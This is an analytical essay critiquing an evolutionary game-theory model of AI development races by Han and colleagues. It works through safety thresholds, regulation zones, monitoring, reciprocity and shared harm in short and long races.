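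The disagreement is about which timescale matters. To take over a safe population of 100, an unsafe newcomer and its imitators must spread to about 40 developers while earning less than everyone else. With β at 0.1, this happens about once in 760 billion attempts. If a new unsafe developer appeared every day, the average wait would be about two billion years. The stationary distribution does not reflect this wait, because it measures only the share of time spent in each state after an unlimited number of takeovers.

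This affects how to read the claim that competition "selects" unsafe development. With the example's values, a safe population resists unsafe newcomers once the setback risk exceeds about 0.67, because an unsafe developer facing safe rivals then earns less than 51. Between 0.67 and about 0.78, where safe conduct becomes risk-dominant, the claim is true of the stationary distribution, but how long an initially safe industry would stay safe depends heavily on the risk. At 0.70, with β still at 0.1, an unsafe newcomer takes over about once in 1,100 attempts, a wait of about three years at one newcomer a day. At 0.75, the industry would stay safe for any period a regulator could care about, so its starting point matters more for policy than the long-run average does. Throughout this range, an initially unsafe industry would take even longer to change. These waits are far shorter when β is small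 or there are only a few developers, because chance then plays a much larger part.

### Selection strength and mutation in real firms

For a company, β represents how closely its safety decisions follow rivals' earnings. A low β could mean that managers cannot see what rivals earn, cannot tell whether safety practices explain those earnings, or care about other things. *Research on dual innovation incentive mechanism*, which applies the Fermi rule to organisations, attributes the noise to limited information, limited reasoning and emotional fluctuations. The rule also assumes that a developer is equally likely to compare itself with any competitor, though companies presumably watch the market leader more closely than a struggling one.

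The table shows how the long-run share of time in which everyone plays AU changes with β, in a population of 100 where AS and AU are the only strategies.

| β | Risk 0.6 | Risk 0.75 | Risk 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 88% | 58% | 20% |
| 0.01 | Over 99.9% | 96% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

Han and colleagues found the same pattern in short races when they varied β from 0.001 to 0.1. A higher β sharpens the boundary between mostly safe and mostly unsafe outcomes without moving it. They also suggest that when β is low, a regulator could help by encouraging the conduct that competition already favours, since developers are slow to find it on their own.

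The effect of β depends on the scale of the payoffs, because the formula multiplies β by the difference in earnings. This complicates comparisons between short and long races. In the example's short race, payoffs differ by tens of units per round. In a race of a million steps, they differ by about one unit, and with β at 0.1, a developer copies a rival that earns one unit more with a probability of only 0.52. Using the same β for both races therefore assumes that relative earnings influence developers much less in the long race.

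Nobody has measured β for AI developers. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, a model of cooperation, sets it at 1 and cites experiments with people, but a figure from a laboratory game would not carry over to a race with different stakes. Imitation is also hard to recognise in data. In one experiment on cooperation, reported in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, players matched the previous move of the neighbour with the highest payoff about 75 per cent of the time. But refusing to cooperate almost always had the highest payoff, so anyone who refused looked like an imitator. Similarly, a company that dropped its precautions for unrelated reasons would look like an imitator if its unsafe rivals were prospering.

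Mutation is any change of strategy that does not come from copying others. *Stable leaders pave the way for cooperation under time-dependent exploration rates* gives learning errors and innovations as examples, and adds that outside shocks may change how often they occur. An AI developer might change strategy in this way when a new chief executive brings different views on safety, or when a team skips a test to see what happens.

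The rare-mutation method requires the mutation rate per update to be far below 1/*Z*, a condition that *When the mean is not enough* (2015) also uses. How far below can affect the results. *Evolution of cooperation under indirect reciprocity and arbitrary exploration rates* models 50 players who decide whether to help each other based on reputation. Once the mutation rate exceeded about 0.1/*Z*, the level of cooperation changed, and so did the ranking of the social norms it compares.

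If the same limit held for a race among 100 developers, only one update in a thousand could be a mutation. If each developer reconsidered its safety practices once a year, the industry would see only one spontaneous change of policy per decade, which seems too few for a young industry with frequent changes of leadership. More frequent changes would keep some safe and some unsafe developers in the population at all times. They would also make it easier to cross a threshold such as the 40 unsafe developers needed at a risk of 0.75, because a new strategy would no longer have to spread from a single developer. The waiting times calculated for rare mutation would then be too long, and the extreme shares in the table would move closer to the middle.

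## Short races: when competition selects unsafe development

A race is short when the prize is worth far more per round than the market, so that *B*/*W* is much larger than *b*. In the worked example, *B*/*W* is 100 and *b* is 4. In a short race, market income, the cost of precautions and the chance of discovery matter so little that the analysis can leave them out and keep only the speed advantage *s* and the setback risk *p_r*. Han and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning applies to other races for one large prize, such as vaccine development, where firms might cut corners in clinical trials.

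### Two thresholds

Two safe developers each earn *B*/(2*W*) per round from the prize. If that amount counts as one unit, the payoffs of a short race are:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | 2*s*(1 − *p_r*) | *s*(1 − *p_r*) |

Developers in an entirely safe population earn 1 each, and those in an entirely unsafe one earn *s*(1 − *p_r*). Safety therefore pays the group if 1 > *s*(1 − *p_r*), which means

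*p_r* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Speed appears in this *group threshold* because the model counts earnings per round, so a prize that arrives sooner is worth more.

Whether imitation favours safety depends on risk dominance, which compares the sums of the two rows. The safe row adds up to 1 and the unsafe row to 3*s*(1 − *p_r*), so safety is risk-dominant if

*p_r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

The 3 in this *imitation threshold* comes from the winner-takes-all rule. A safe developer that races once against a safe rival and once against an unsafe one wins half a prize in total. An unsafe developer wins one and a half prizes in the same two races, three times as much, before allowing for setbacks.

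With *s* = 1.5, the group threshold is 0.33 and the imitation threshold is 0.78. Including the market income and the cost of precautions changes these only to 0.34 and 0.775. Even if the race took 1,000 steps instead of 100, so that the prize was worth only two and a half times the market benefit in each round, the thresholds would be 0.37 and 0.75. The formulas are therefore useful even for races in which the prize is far from overwhelming.

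Adding the conditionally safe strategy does not change either threshold, because copying an unsafe rival gains so little in a short race.

### Three zones

Han and colleagues use the two thresholds to divide short races into three zones. The innovation zone lies below the group threshold, where imitation favours unsafe work and developers earn more when all of them are unsafe. The compliance zone lies above the imitation threshold, where imitation favours safety and developers earn more when all of them are safe. The dilemma zone lies between the thresholds, where developers would earn more if they were all safe, but imitation leads them to unsafe work.

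Han and colleagues checked these boundaries by calculating the stationary distribution numerically for many combinations of speed and risk, with *Z* = 100, β = 0.1 and a race of 100 steps. The results matched the formulas; at *s* = 1.5, for example, the population was mostly unsafe at a risk of 0.6 and mostly safe at 0.9. This shows that the formulas lose little accuracy by leaving out the market and treating the population as very large. It is not independent evidence that developers behave this way, because the calculation uses the same payoffs and copying rule. When people played a version of the race with a much smaller prize, Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in unsafe choices between maximum risks of 0.6 and 0.9.

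The population's behaviour changes abruptly at the imitation threshold. With the example's values and only the always safe and always unsafe strategies available, the population is unsafe 99 per cent of the time at a risk of 0.774 and 1 per cent of the time at 0.782.

As the risk rises from zero, average earnings in an unsafe population fall steadily from 77 per round to about 17 just below the imitation threshold. Above the threshold the population becomes safe, and the average jumps to 51. Just below the threshold, developers earn about a third of what they would earn if all were safe, whatever the speed advantage. A discovery that made unsafe work less dangerous could therefore leave developers worse off in the long run. If it lowered the risk from 0.8 to 0.7, imitation would favour unsafe work, and average earnings would fall from 51 to 23.

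### Can safety sustain itself?

The zones do not distinguish between a dilemma in which safe conduct always unravels and one in which it could last once established. A third threshold, calculated here from the same payoffs, separates the two. A developer facing a safe rival earns 1 by being safe and 2*s*(1 − *p_r*) by being unsafe. Safe play is therefore a best reply to safe play only if

*p_r* > 1 − 1/(2*s*).

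With *s* = 1.5, this *best-reply threshold* is 0.67, which lies inside the dilemma zone. With the example's values, unsafe play remains a best reply to unsafe play up to a risk of 0.99.

| Speed advantage *s* | Group threshold | Best-reply threshold | Imitation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

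Between 0.33 and 0.67, the race resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Even if every developer took precautions, one that stopped would earn more, and others would copy it. A campaign that persuaded the whole industry to take precautions would therefore fail as soon as a few developers skipped them. Only a change in the payoffs would help, such as a penalty for skipping precautions or a reward for taking them, and it would have to stay in place as long as developers kept racing.

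Between 0.67 and 0.78, developers have a coordination problem instead. No developer gains by switching to unsafe development when all the others are safe, or by being the first to switch to safe development. To make an unsafe industry safe, enough developers have to switch together, perhaps through a common standard or a temporary subsidy. The others will then imitate them, and the subsidy can end.

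Safe developers earn more than unsafe ones only after enough developers have switched to safe development. The share required depends on the risk, and the table gives it for a large population.

| Setback risk | Share that must already be safe |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | No share is enough |
| 0.67 | 97% |
| 0.70 | 81% |
| 0.75 | 59% |
| 0.80 | 42% |
| 0.90 | 17% |

Temporary help is therefore much more promising at 0.75 than at 0.67. Near 0.67, almost the whole industry would have to switch to safe development at the same time, and a few unsafe newcomers could undo the change. At 0.70, a regulator would probably have to step in repeatedly, because such a reversal took about three years to occur with one newcomer a day.

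The part of the dilemma zone below the best-reply threshold requires the lasting kind of remedy. This part is 1/(2*s*) wide and the whole zone is 2/(3*s*) wide, so it makes up three quarters of the zone for any *s*.

A safe and an unsafe equilibrium can coexist even without imitation. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two profit-maximising firms that continuously choose their speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If either firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Firms that are level with each other can both pause until their capabilities are too far ahead of safety research, after which they race. But there is also an equilibrium in which they race, even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can. Firms that plan ahead can therefore face the same coordination problem, although in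 this model they share the risk of disaster.

### Slowing unsafe developers down

Han and colleagues conclude that controlling the speed of development appears essential in short races, but the formulas only partly support this. A smaller speed advantage lowers the imitation threshold, but never below two thirds as long as unsafe developers are any faster. At a risk of 0.6, a race is in the dilemma zone for every speed advantage between 1 and 2.5. Reducing the advantage from 1.5 to 1.1 at that risk would not make imitation favour safety, because a developer that finishes slightly ahead still takes the whole prize.

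Removing the speed advantage completely would have a far larger effect. If safe and unsafe developers moved at exactly the same speed, they would always tie and split the prize. With the example's values, a safe developer would then average 51 against any rival and an unsafe one 52 · (1 − *p_r*), so taking precautions would be the better choice at any risk above 2 per cent. This threshold drops suddenly from two thirds to almost zero, again because of the winner-takes-all rule. If a close second place earned a share of the prize, partly reducing the speed advantage would help too.

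### More than two developers

The supplement to the baseline preprint extends the race to *N* developers who compete for one prize. *N* is the number of developers in a single race, and *Z* is the population size. If all *N* are safe, they finish together and each gets *B*/(*NW*) per round. If any are unsafe, the unsafe ones split the prize and the safe ones get none of it.

The group threshold does not depend on *N*. In a population that is all safe or all unsafe, each developer gets 1/*N* of the prize, so *N* cancels out and safety is still better for the group if *p_r* > 1 − 1/*s*.

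The imitation threshold does change. A safe developer wins something only when all its *N* − 1 rivals are safe, and then it gets 1/*N* of the prize. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize if it is the only unsafe one, half if there are two, a third if there are three, and so on down to 1/*N*. Over all the mixtures that a population passes through during a takeover, each number of unsafe rivals carries equal weight. The comparison is therefore between

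1/*N* for safe developers and *s*(1 − *p_r*) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*) for unsafe ones.

Writing *H_N* for the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*, imitation favours safety if

*p_r* > 1 − 1/(*N* · *H_N* · *s*).

For two developers, *H_N* is 1.5, which gives the earlier formula. For five, it is about 2.28, and the threshold rises to 0.94 when *s* = 1.5. The best-reply threshold, again calculated from the same payoffs, becomes 1 − 1/(*Ns*), because an unsafe developer among safe ones gets the whole prize instead of 1/*N* of it.

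| Developers in the race | Group threshold | Best-reply threshold | Imitation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Larger races favour unsafe work because one unsafe entrant is enough to deprive everyone else of the prize. If a tenth of the population is unsafe, a safe developer with one rival has a 90 per cent chance of racing only against other safe developers. With four rivals the chance is 66 per cent, and with nine it is 39 per cent. The incentive to be unsafe also grows with the size of the race. In a race of five safe developers, one that abandons its precautions goes from a fifth of the prize to all of it, before allowing for the setback.

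At a risk of 0.9, imitation favours unsafe development, even though five safe developers would average a payoff of 19.8 each and five unsafe ones 3.1.

Under Han and colleagues' formula, the compliance zone shrinks toward nothing as the number of developers, *N*, grows. They write that it disappears in larger races, but with five developers it still covers risks above 0.94. The calculation assumes that extra developers do not change the size of the prize, the risk or the rule that only the fastest win the prize. Competitors who aimed at different parts of a market would reduce one another's chances less. The language models studied by Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Are More Diverse* did not become steadily less safe as the group grew from three players to five.

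### When a regulator should act

Han and colleagues conclude that a short race needs regulation only in the dilemma zone. In the compliance zone, they argue, requiring precautions has no effect because developers adopt them anyway. In the innovation zone, requiring them may reduce welfare, at least if welfare means developers' average earnings and excludes harm to anyone else. At a risk of 0.2, for example, unsafe developers average 61.6 and safe ones 51.

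Their popular article in The Conversation gives broader advice. It divides races into "sprints" and "marathons", and recommends that regulators establish how long each race will last and regulate the sprints. But knowing that a race is short is not enough to tell which zone it is in, so a regulator following this advice would also impose precautions on short races in the innovation zone, where the baseline paper warns against them.

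To tell which zone a race is in, a regulator would also need to know the speed advantage, the setback risk and the number of competitors. Modest errors can change the answer. At a risk of 0.4, a race is in the dilemma zone if skipping precautions makes developers 1.5 times as fast, and in the innovation zone if it makes them twice as fast. In a later paper from the research group, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) note that regulators would need to know the exact risk and speed in advance to limit a penalty to the dilemma zone. They therefore propose letting developers choose whether to bind themselves to safety.

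Requiring precautions can still be the better choice when a regulator does not know which zone a race is in, because the two possible mistakes differ in size. In the example, requiring precautions in the innovation zone lowers developers' payoffs by at most 26 per round, when the risk is zero. Failing to require them in the dilemma zone lowers payoffs by up to 34, when the risk is just below the imitation threshold. If the regulator knows only that the risk is between zero and that threshold, with every value equally likely, safe developers would average 51 and unsafe ones 47. Requiring precautions everywhere would then be slightly better than leaving the industry alone, even judged only by developers' own payoffs. The comparison reverses if the speed advantage exceeds about 1.67, and it would change with different beliefs about the risk.

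The claim that regulation has no effect in the compliance zone also depends on whether the industry starts out safe or unsafe. At a risk of 0.8, imitation favours safety in the long run, but with β at 0.1, a conditionally safe newcomer would take over an unsafe industry of 100 developers only about once in ten trillion attempts. If the industry is already unsafe, temporary regulation could therefore make a large and lasting difference.

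## Long races: monitoring, reciprocity and too much caution

A race is long when the market pays far more per round than the prize does, so that *B*/*W* is much smaller than *b*. In Han and colleagues' example, a race of a million steps, finishing first hardly matters. Developers earn most of their income from intermediate products, and a rival has plenty of time to retaliate.

### Three new thresholds

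If the analysis leaves out the prize and nobody discovers unsafe work, the example's average payoffs per round are:

| | Against AS | Against AU | Against CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AS** | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| **AU** | 2.4 · (1 − *p_r*) | 2 · (1 − *p_r*) | 2 · (1 − *p_r*) |
| **CS** | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Safe developers earn 1 each among themselves and unsafe ones earn 2 · (1 − *p_r*), so safety pays the group if the setback risk is above 0.5. With monitoring, the condition is

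*p_r* > 1 − (*b* − 2*c*) / [*b* · (1 − *p_fo*²)].

The threshold does not depend on the speed advantage *s*. In a short race, speed mattered to the group because it brought the prize sooner, but in a long race two equally fast developers split the market in half however fast they are. The threshold depends instead on the cost of precautions, which made almost no difference in a short race. Without monitoring, it is 2*c*/*b*, the share of a safe developer's market income that precautions use up. It is as high as 0.5 in the example because precautions use up half of that income. If they used up a tenth, the threshold would be 0.1.

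The "always safe" strategy risk-dominates "always unsafe" if the sum of its payoffs against the two strategies, 1.6, is more than 4.4 · (1 − *p_r*), which requires a risk above 0.64. Speed still matters here because a faster developer takes a larger share of the market from a safe rival. With *s* = 5, the threshold would be 0.88.

For the conditionally safe strategy, the comparison is between 3 and 4 · (1 − *p_r*), so the threshold is only 0.25. This threshold is half the group threshold for any values of *b*, *c* and *p_fo*.

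### What reciprocity now achieves

An "always unsafe" developer still gets ahead of a conditionally safe one in the first round and finishes first. But in a long race, both the first round and the prize are negligible. In all later rounds, both developers skip precautions and split the market equally.

Retaliation protects the conditionally safe developer much more than it punishes its rival. The conditionally safe developer earns 2 per round instead of the 0.6 that an "always safe" developer gets, while the unsafe rival's income falls only from 2.4 to 2, before the setback. Unlike in the usual studies of reciprocity, where mutual defection is bad for both players, here it is better for both than mutual restraint if the risk is ignored.

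At a risk of 0.4, developers earn 1.2 each when all are unsafe and 1 each when all are conditionally safe, so the group does better if everyone is unsafe. Imitation still favours conditional safety, because a conditionally safe newcomer in an unsafe population earns 2 while the others earn 1.2. As developers copy the newcomer, conditionally safe developers meet one another more often, and in those meetings both stay safe and earn 1. Between risks of 0.25 and 0.5, the population can therefore settle on safe work even though everyone would earn more if all were unsafe.

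An unsafe newcomer in a conditionally safe population also earns more than its neighbours (1.2 compared with about 1), so each strategy can invade the other. Under the replicator equation, the two would coexist, with 80 per cent of developers conditionally safe. Every developer would then earn 1.2, the same as in an unsafe population. The loss from too much caution arises only because the rare-mutation method rules out lasting mixtures.

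### A missing risk

The conditionally safe strategy gets a payoff of 2 against an unsafe rival only because the payoff table exempts it from setbacks. In a long race without monitoring, this exemption alone produces the result.

If conditionally safe developers face the setback risk too, they earn 2 · (1 − *p_r*) against an unsafe rival, and they risk-dominate it if

1 + 2 · (1 − *p_r*) > 4 · (1 − *p_r*), or *p_r* > 0.5.

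This is exactly the group threshold, because a developer facing a conditionally safe rival effectively decides whether both are safe or both are unsafe. Its own interest therefore matches the pair's, and imitation leads to neither too much caution nor too little.

The next table shows how often the population is unsafe in the long run, calculated from these payoffs for 100 developers with β = 0.1 and no monitoring.

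| Setback risk | Better for the group | AS and AU only | With CS, exempt from setbacks | With CS, exposed to setbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Unsafe | 99% | 14% | 76% |
| 0.6 | Safe | 69% | 3% | 29% |

Reciprocity still helps when the risk applies to everyone. At a risk of 0.6, it reduces the unsafe share from 69 to 29 per cent. But at a risk of 0.4, most of the excess caution disappears when the exemption is removed. The threshold for conditional safety also rises, to 0.5, in a version of the model where a setback ruins both developers in a race, described in the supplement to the baseline preprint.

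The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han has a similar exemption, since only players who win or tie can suffer a setback. That is reasonable when the prize is most of what a developer can lose. But in a long race, both developers sell unsafe products for almost all of it, and the one exempt from risk is less than a round behind.

The results also depend on which strategies a model includes. Fernández Domingos and Han model a much shorter race and add a strategy that Han and colleagues do not include, which starts unsafe and then copies its rival. It does best at intermediate risk. If both developers use it, neither ever takes precautions, so reciprocity alone does not guarantee safety.

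### Monitoring

In a long race, discovery matters because it affects market income, which is nearly all the income there is. The thresholds for the example change as follows:

| Chance of discovery per round | Safety pays the group above | AS risk-dominates AU above | CS risk-dominates AU above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
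| 0.6 | 0.22 | Any risk | 0.11 |

Once the chance of discovery exceeds about 0.39, "always safe" resists unsafe developers better than conditional safety does. This is because a developer that keeps taking precautions gets the whole market whenever its rival is caught, while one that retaliates by skipping precautions can be caught too.

Monitoring also creates excess caution that does not depend on the exemption. When only one of two developers is caught, the other gains its customers, so the pair loses its market income only if both are caught. With a discovery chance of 0.4, two unsafe developers earn 1.68 each before setbacks, not much less than 2. But an unsafe developer facing a safe one earns 1.44 instead of 2.4, while the safe one's income rises from 0.6 to 1.56. Monitoring therefore deters individual developers from unsafe work well before that work becomes unprofitable for the group.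 At this level of monitoring, imitation favours "always safe" at risks between 0.18 and 0.40, where developers would earn more if all were unsafe.

Han and colleagues find that less monitoring raises average payoffs when the setback risk is low or intermediate. For example, with a setback risk of 0.2 and a 0.5 chance that unsafe work is discovered, imitation favours safe work, which yields a payoff of 1 each, although an unsafe population would get 1.2 each. Without monitoring, imitation would favour unsafe work, and an unsafe population would get 1.6 each.

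When the setback risk is high, they find that an intermediate level of monitoring gives the highest average payoff. Some monitoring helps safe developers keep out unsafe ones, but a very high level probably does harm by lowering the payoff of those who retaliate. The benefit of monitoring is tiny, though. At a risk of 0.6 and with β at 0.1, the population in the published model is already safe about 97 per cent of the time without any monitoring, and its average payoff is within 1 per cent of the maximum.

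The harsher rule, under which a developer caught working unsafely also loses its market income in later rounds, matters far more in a long race than in a short one. If the penalty lasts for a substantial part of the race, even a small chance of discovery has the same effect as certain discovery. For example, with a 1 per cent chance of discovery and a penalty of 1,000 rounds, an unsafe developer keeps only about a tenth of its usual market income, so safe work pays better at any setback risk.

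Such a penalty therefore puts every long race in the compliance zone, but partly by destroying what unsafe developers would have earned. At a setback risk of 0.1, developers in an unmonitored unsafe population earn 1.8 each, and those in the safe population that replaces it earn 1, a loss that the zones don't show. Han and colleagues acknowledge that very strict monitoring both removes the dilemma and lowers average payoffs.

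### More developers in the race

With *N* developers and no monitoring, safety raises the group's payoff only if the risk exceeds *Nc*/*b*. In the example, this threshold rises from 0.5 for two developers to 0.75 for three and 1 for four. The threshold for conditional safety stays at *c*/*b*, or 0.25, so the range of risks in which developers are too cautious grows with the number of competitors.

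The group threshold rises with the number of developers because the model assumes that the market's total value stays at *b* however many developers share it, while each pays the full cost of precautions. Four safe developers each get 1 from the market and spend all of it on safety. Five would lose money, and Han and colleagues raise *b* to 6 in their examples with five developers. If each new developer brought its own customers, the group threshold would not need to rise. If conditionally safe developers were not exempt from the setback risk, the two thresholds would coincide for any *N*.

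### Should anyone encourage risk-taking?

Han and colleagues write that in the long race's dilemma zone, "unsafe behaviour (speedy innovation) should be promoted" because developers are more cautious than is good for them. They discuss weaker monitoring as a remedy.

In a long race, though, the gain from unsafe work comes from saving the cost of precautions, not from speed. Faster developers do not enlarge the market, and the prize is too small to matter. At a risk of 0.4, each developer saves the 1 it would have spent on precautions and loses an average of 0.8 through setbacks, for a net gain of 0.2. The model thus supports cutting precautions that cost more than the losses they prevent. It leaves out any benefits of faster innovation in a long race, such as patients getting a better diagnosis sooner.

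The calculation includes only developers' earnings, not harm to anyone outside the race. It also assumes that customers pay no more for a safe product. Where monitoring is weak, the advice also depends on the exemption from setbacks.

The model also assumes that the total setback risk *p_r* stays the same however many rounds a developer works without precautions. If the risk builds up evenly, a total of 0.4 means a chance of about 1 in 130 per unsafe round in a race of 100 steps, but only about 1 in 1.3 million in a race of a million steps. Each unsafe round is therefore ten thousand times safer in the longer race. If unsafe rounds were equally dangerous in both races, a setback would be almost certain in the longer one, and there would be no case for encouraging risk.

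The research group's advice has varied. In The Conversation, the group wrote only that "marathons" need regulation less urgently, and warned that regulation can hold them back. A conference abstract, *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development* (Han, Santos and colleagues, 2021), notes that with monitoring, winning companies in a long race work unsafely only when the risk is low. It then recommends regulating "such risk-taking", which seems to reverse the baseline paper's conclusion.

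### Telling a short race from a long one

To classify a race, one would divide the value of finishing first by the number of steps that remain and compare the result with the income from intermediate products over one step. In the example, the two are equal at 2,500 steps. The change from short to long is gradual, as the thresholds without monitoring show:

| Steps to the goal | Prize per round | Safety pays the group above | CS risk-dominates AU above |
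|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The thresholds cross at about 9,100 steps, where the prize per round is worth a little over a quarter of the market benefit. Developers are too reckless over a range of risks in shorter races, and too cautious over a range of risks in longer ones. A regulator who confused a race of 1,000 steps with one of 100,000 could therefore push developers in the wrong direction. Mistakes near the crossing point would matter less, because imitation there favours what is best for the group at almost every risk.

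Developers in the same industry may reach different answers because they disagree about every part of this comparison. Han and colleagues note that expert predictions about when AI will reach various goals differ widely. In their 2021 abstract, they expected self-driving cars to become safer than average human drivers fairly soon, but AI that can do everything people do to arrive only in the distant future. A laboratory that expects such an AI within a few years would classify the same race as short. So might a government that thinks the first country to build it will gain a lasting advantage, since that makes the prize larger. An established company with many paying customers also earns more between breakthroughs than a start-up with none, so it may be in a long race while the start-up is in a short one.

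The model gives all developers the same prize, market and race length, so it cannot represent this disagreement directly. But its reciprocal strategy suggests that if one company drops its precautions because it believes the finish is near, a conditionally safe rival will drop its own in the next round, even if the rival is sure the finish is decades away.

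## Who bears the harm, and what counts as welfare

The boundaries between the zones depend on which conduct is better for the group, and in the baseline model the group consists only of developers. Han and colleagues define social welfare as the population's average payoff. They write in the preprint that AI development should benefit developers and "interested users in society", but the condition they derive compares only developers' earnings when all act safely with their earnings when all act unsafely. It includes customers only as a source of income and leaves out bystanders.

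The model at least measures payoffs. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) warns that researchers often judge a mechanism by how much cooperation it produces, even though its costs can leave the population worse off. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) states that models of outside intervention largely overlook welfare.

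The choice of whose payoffs to count matters for policy, because the group's later papers on incentives and voluntary commitments use the same three zones. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that sanctioning all unsafe work can lower welfare in some short races by over-regulating "beneficial innovation". That conclusion holds only if unsafe work really is better in the innovation zone.

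### Harm to rivals

In the baseline model, a setback harms only the developer that skipped precautions. Han and colleagues acknowledge that rivals and society may suffer too, but hold that the developer faces the greater threat. They cite, among other works, the race model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). But as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, a disaster in that model leaves every firm with nothing. This might happen if the disaster led to a complete ban on the technology.

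*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) offers a newer defence. It repeats the group's earlier contrast with climate change and adds that many of the most severe harms of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and immediate users. But users are not developers, so the argument also supports counting harm to outsiders.

The supplement to the baseline preprint tests a version with shared harm. When an unsafe developer suffers a setback, its safe rival loses a fraction γ of its payoff. If γ is 0, the harm is private, as in the baseline, and if γ is 1, both developers lose their entire payoff. On average, a safe developer facing an unsafe one keeps a fraction 1 − γ*p_r* of what it would otherwise earn.

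This changes almost nothing in a short race, because a safe developer that has lost the prize earns little else. In the worked example it earns 0.6 per round, and losing all of that moves the imitation threshold only from 0.775 to 0.777.

In a long race, unsafe play becomes more common. Suppose nobody monitors, the setback risk is 0.7, and the only strategies are "always safe" and "always unsafe". An unsafe developer facing a safe one averages 0.72 per round whatever γ is. The safe one averages 0.6 if harm is private, but only 0.18 if γ is 1. Because imitation depends on who earns more, an unsafe developer gains ground by damaging its rival even though its own earnings stay the same. At this risk, the damage is enough to switch imitation from favouring safe work to favouring unsafe work, and developers end up with 0.6 each instead of 1.

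The published result also depends on the payoffs assigned when two unsafe developers face each other. Both keep their gains with probability 1 − *p_r*, the same as if harm were private, which is correct if one disaster strikes both at once. If each can fail independently and either failure ruins the other, both keep their gains only when neither fails, with probability (1 − *p_r*)². The last column of the table uses this second probability, with the model's definitions and the example's values without monitoring.

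| Risk above which … | Private harm | γ = 1, as published | γ = 1, separate failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short race: safety pays the group | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Short race: imitation favours safety | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Long race: safety pays the group | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Long race: AS risk-dominates AU | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Long race: CS risk-dominates AU | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

With separate failures, the short-race thresholds do change, and "always safe" does slightly better in a long race than under private harm. Shared harm therefore favours unsafe developers only if it hurts safe rivals more than unsafe ones. If a setback reduced every rival's payoff by the same fixed amount, safe and unsafe developers would lose equally from meeting unsafe ones, and developers would copy each other's strategies as before. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025)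 describes a similar cancellation among players who plan ahead. A catastrophe would harm them all alike, so a higher risk of one does not stop their race.

Shared harm can restrain developers when there is nothing to win by being first. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, laboratories that publish every capability finding immediately slow to the pace they would choose together, because none can get ahead and each bears all the hazard that its research adds. In the model's illustrative calibration, the contest for the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the excess danger from racing if catastrophe at full speed has a probability of 75 per cent, and for 44 per cent if that probability is 25 per cent.

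Han and colleagues say in the published paper's abstract that their results "remain robust" when setbacks are collective. This claim is too strong for long races. When γ is 1 and nobody monitors, conditional safety spreads only when the risk is high enough for safety to benefit the group, so the excess caution that motivated the advice to promote risk-taking disappears. They acknowledge this in the preprint's main text and present it as an advantage of shared risk, since more developers then take worthwhile risks.

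The variant is also technically flawed because it can make a disaster help the safe developer. A disaster removes a fraction of that developer's payoff, calculated after subtracting the cost of precautions. In the example, this payoff is negative once unsafe developers are more than three times as fast, so removing part of it reduces the safe developer's loss.

### Harm to everyone else

Harm to customers and bystanders is easy to add. The following calculation is not in the baseline paper, but it uses the paper's definitions. Suppose that a setback costs outsiders an amount *E* for each round that the unsafe developer worked. In a short race, each developer in a safe population produces *B*/(2*W*) per round. In an unsafe population, each produces (1 − *p_r*) · *sB*/(2*W*) for itself and an expected loss of *p_r* · *E* for others. Safety is better for society if

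*p_r* > (*s* − 1) / (*s* + 2*WE*/*B*).

If *E* is zero, this is the original group threshold. With *s* = 1.5 and *E* ten times *B*/(2*W*), the threshold falls from 0.33 to 0.04.

It helps to express the harm as a total. Let *h* be what one setback costs outsiders, as a multiple of the prize. An unsafe developer works for *W*/*s* rounds, so *h* = *EW*/(*sB*), and the condition becomes

*p_r* > (1 − 1/*s*) / (1 + 2*h*).

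Harm to outsiders therefore divides the original threshold by 1 + 2*h*, whatever the speed advantage. If the harm from a setback equals the value of the prize, the threshold falls to a third, from 0.33 to 0.11. In the case where the threshold falls to 0.04, the harm is about 3.3 times the prize.

Developers do not bear this harm, so imitation still favours unsafe work up to a risk of 0.78. The innovation zone shrinks as the dilemma zone expands into part of it. At a risk of 0.2, unsafe developers earn an average of 61.6 per round. If outsiders lose ten times *B*/(2*W*), or 500 per round, the expected harm is 100 per round, and society has a net loss of 38.4 per round for each unsafe developer.

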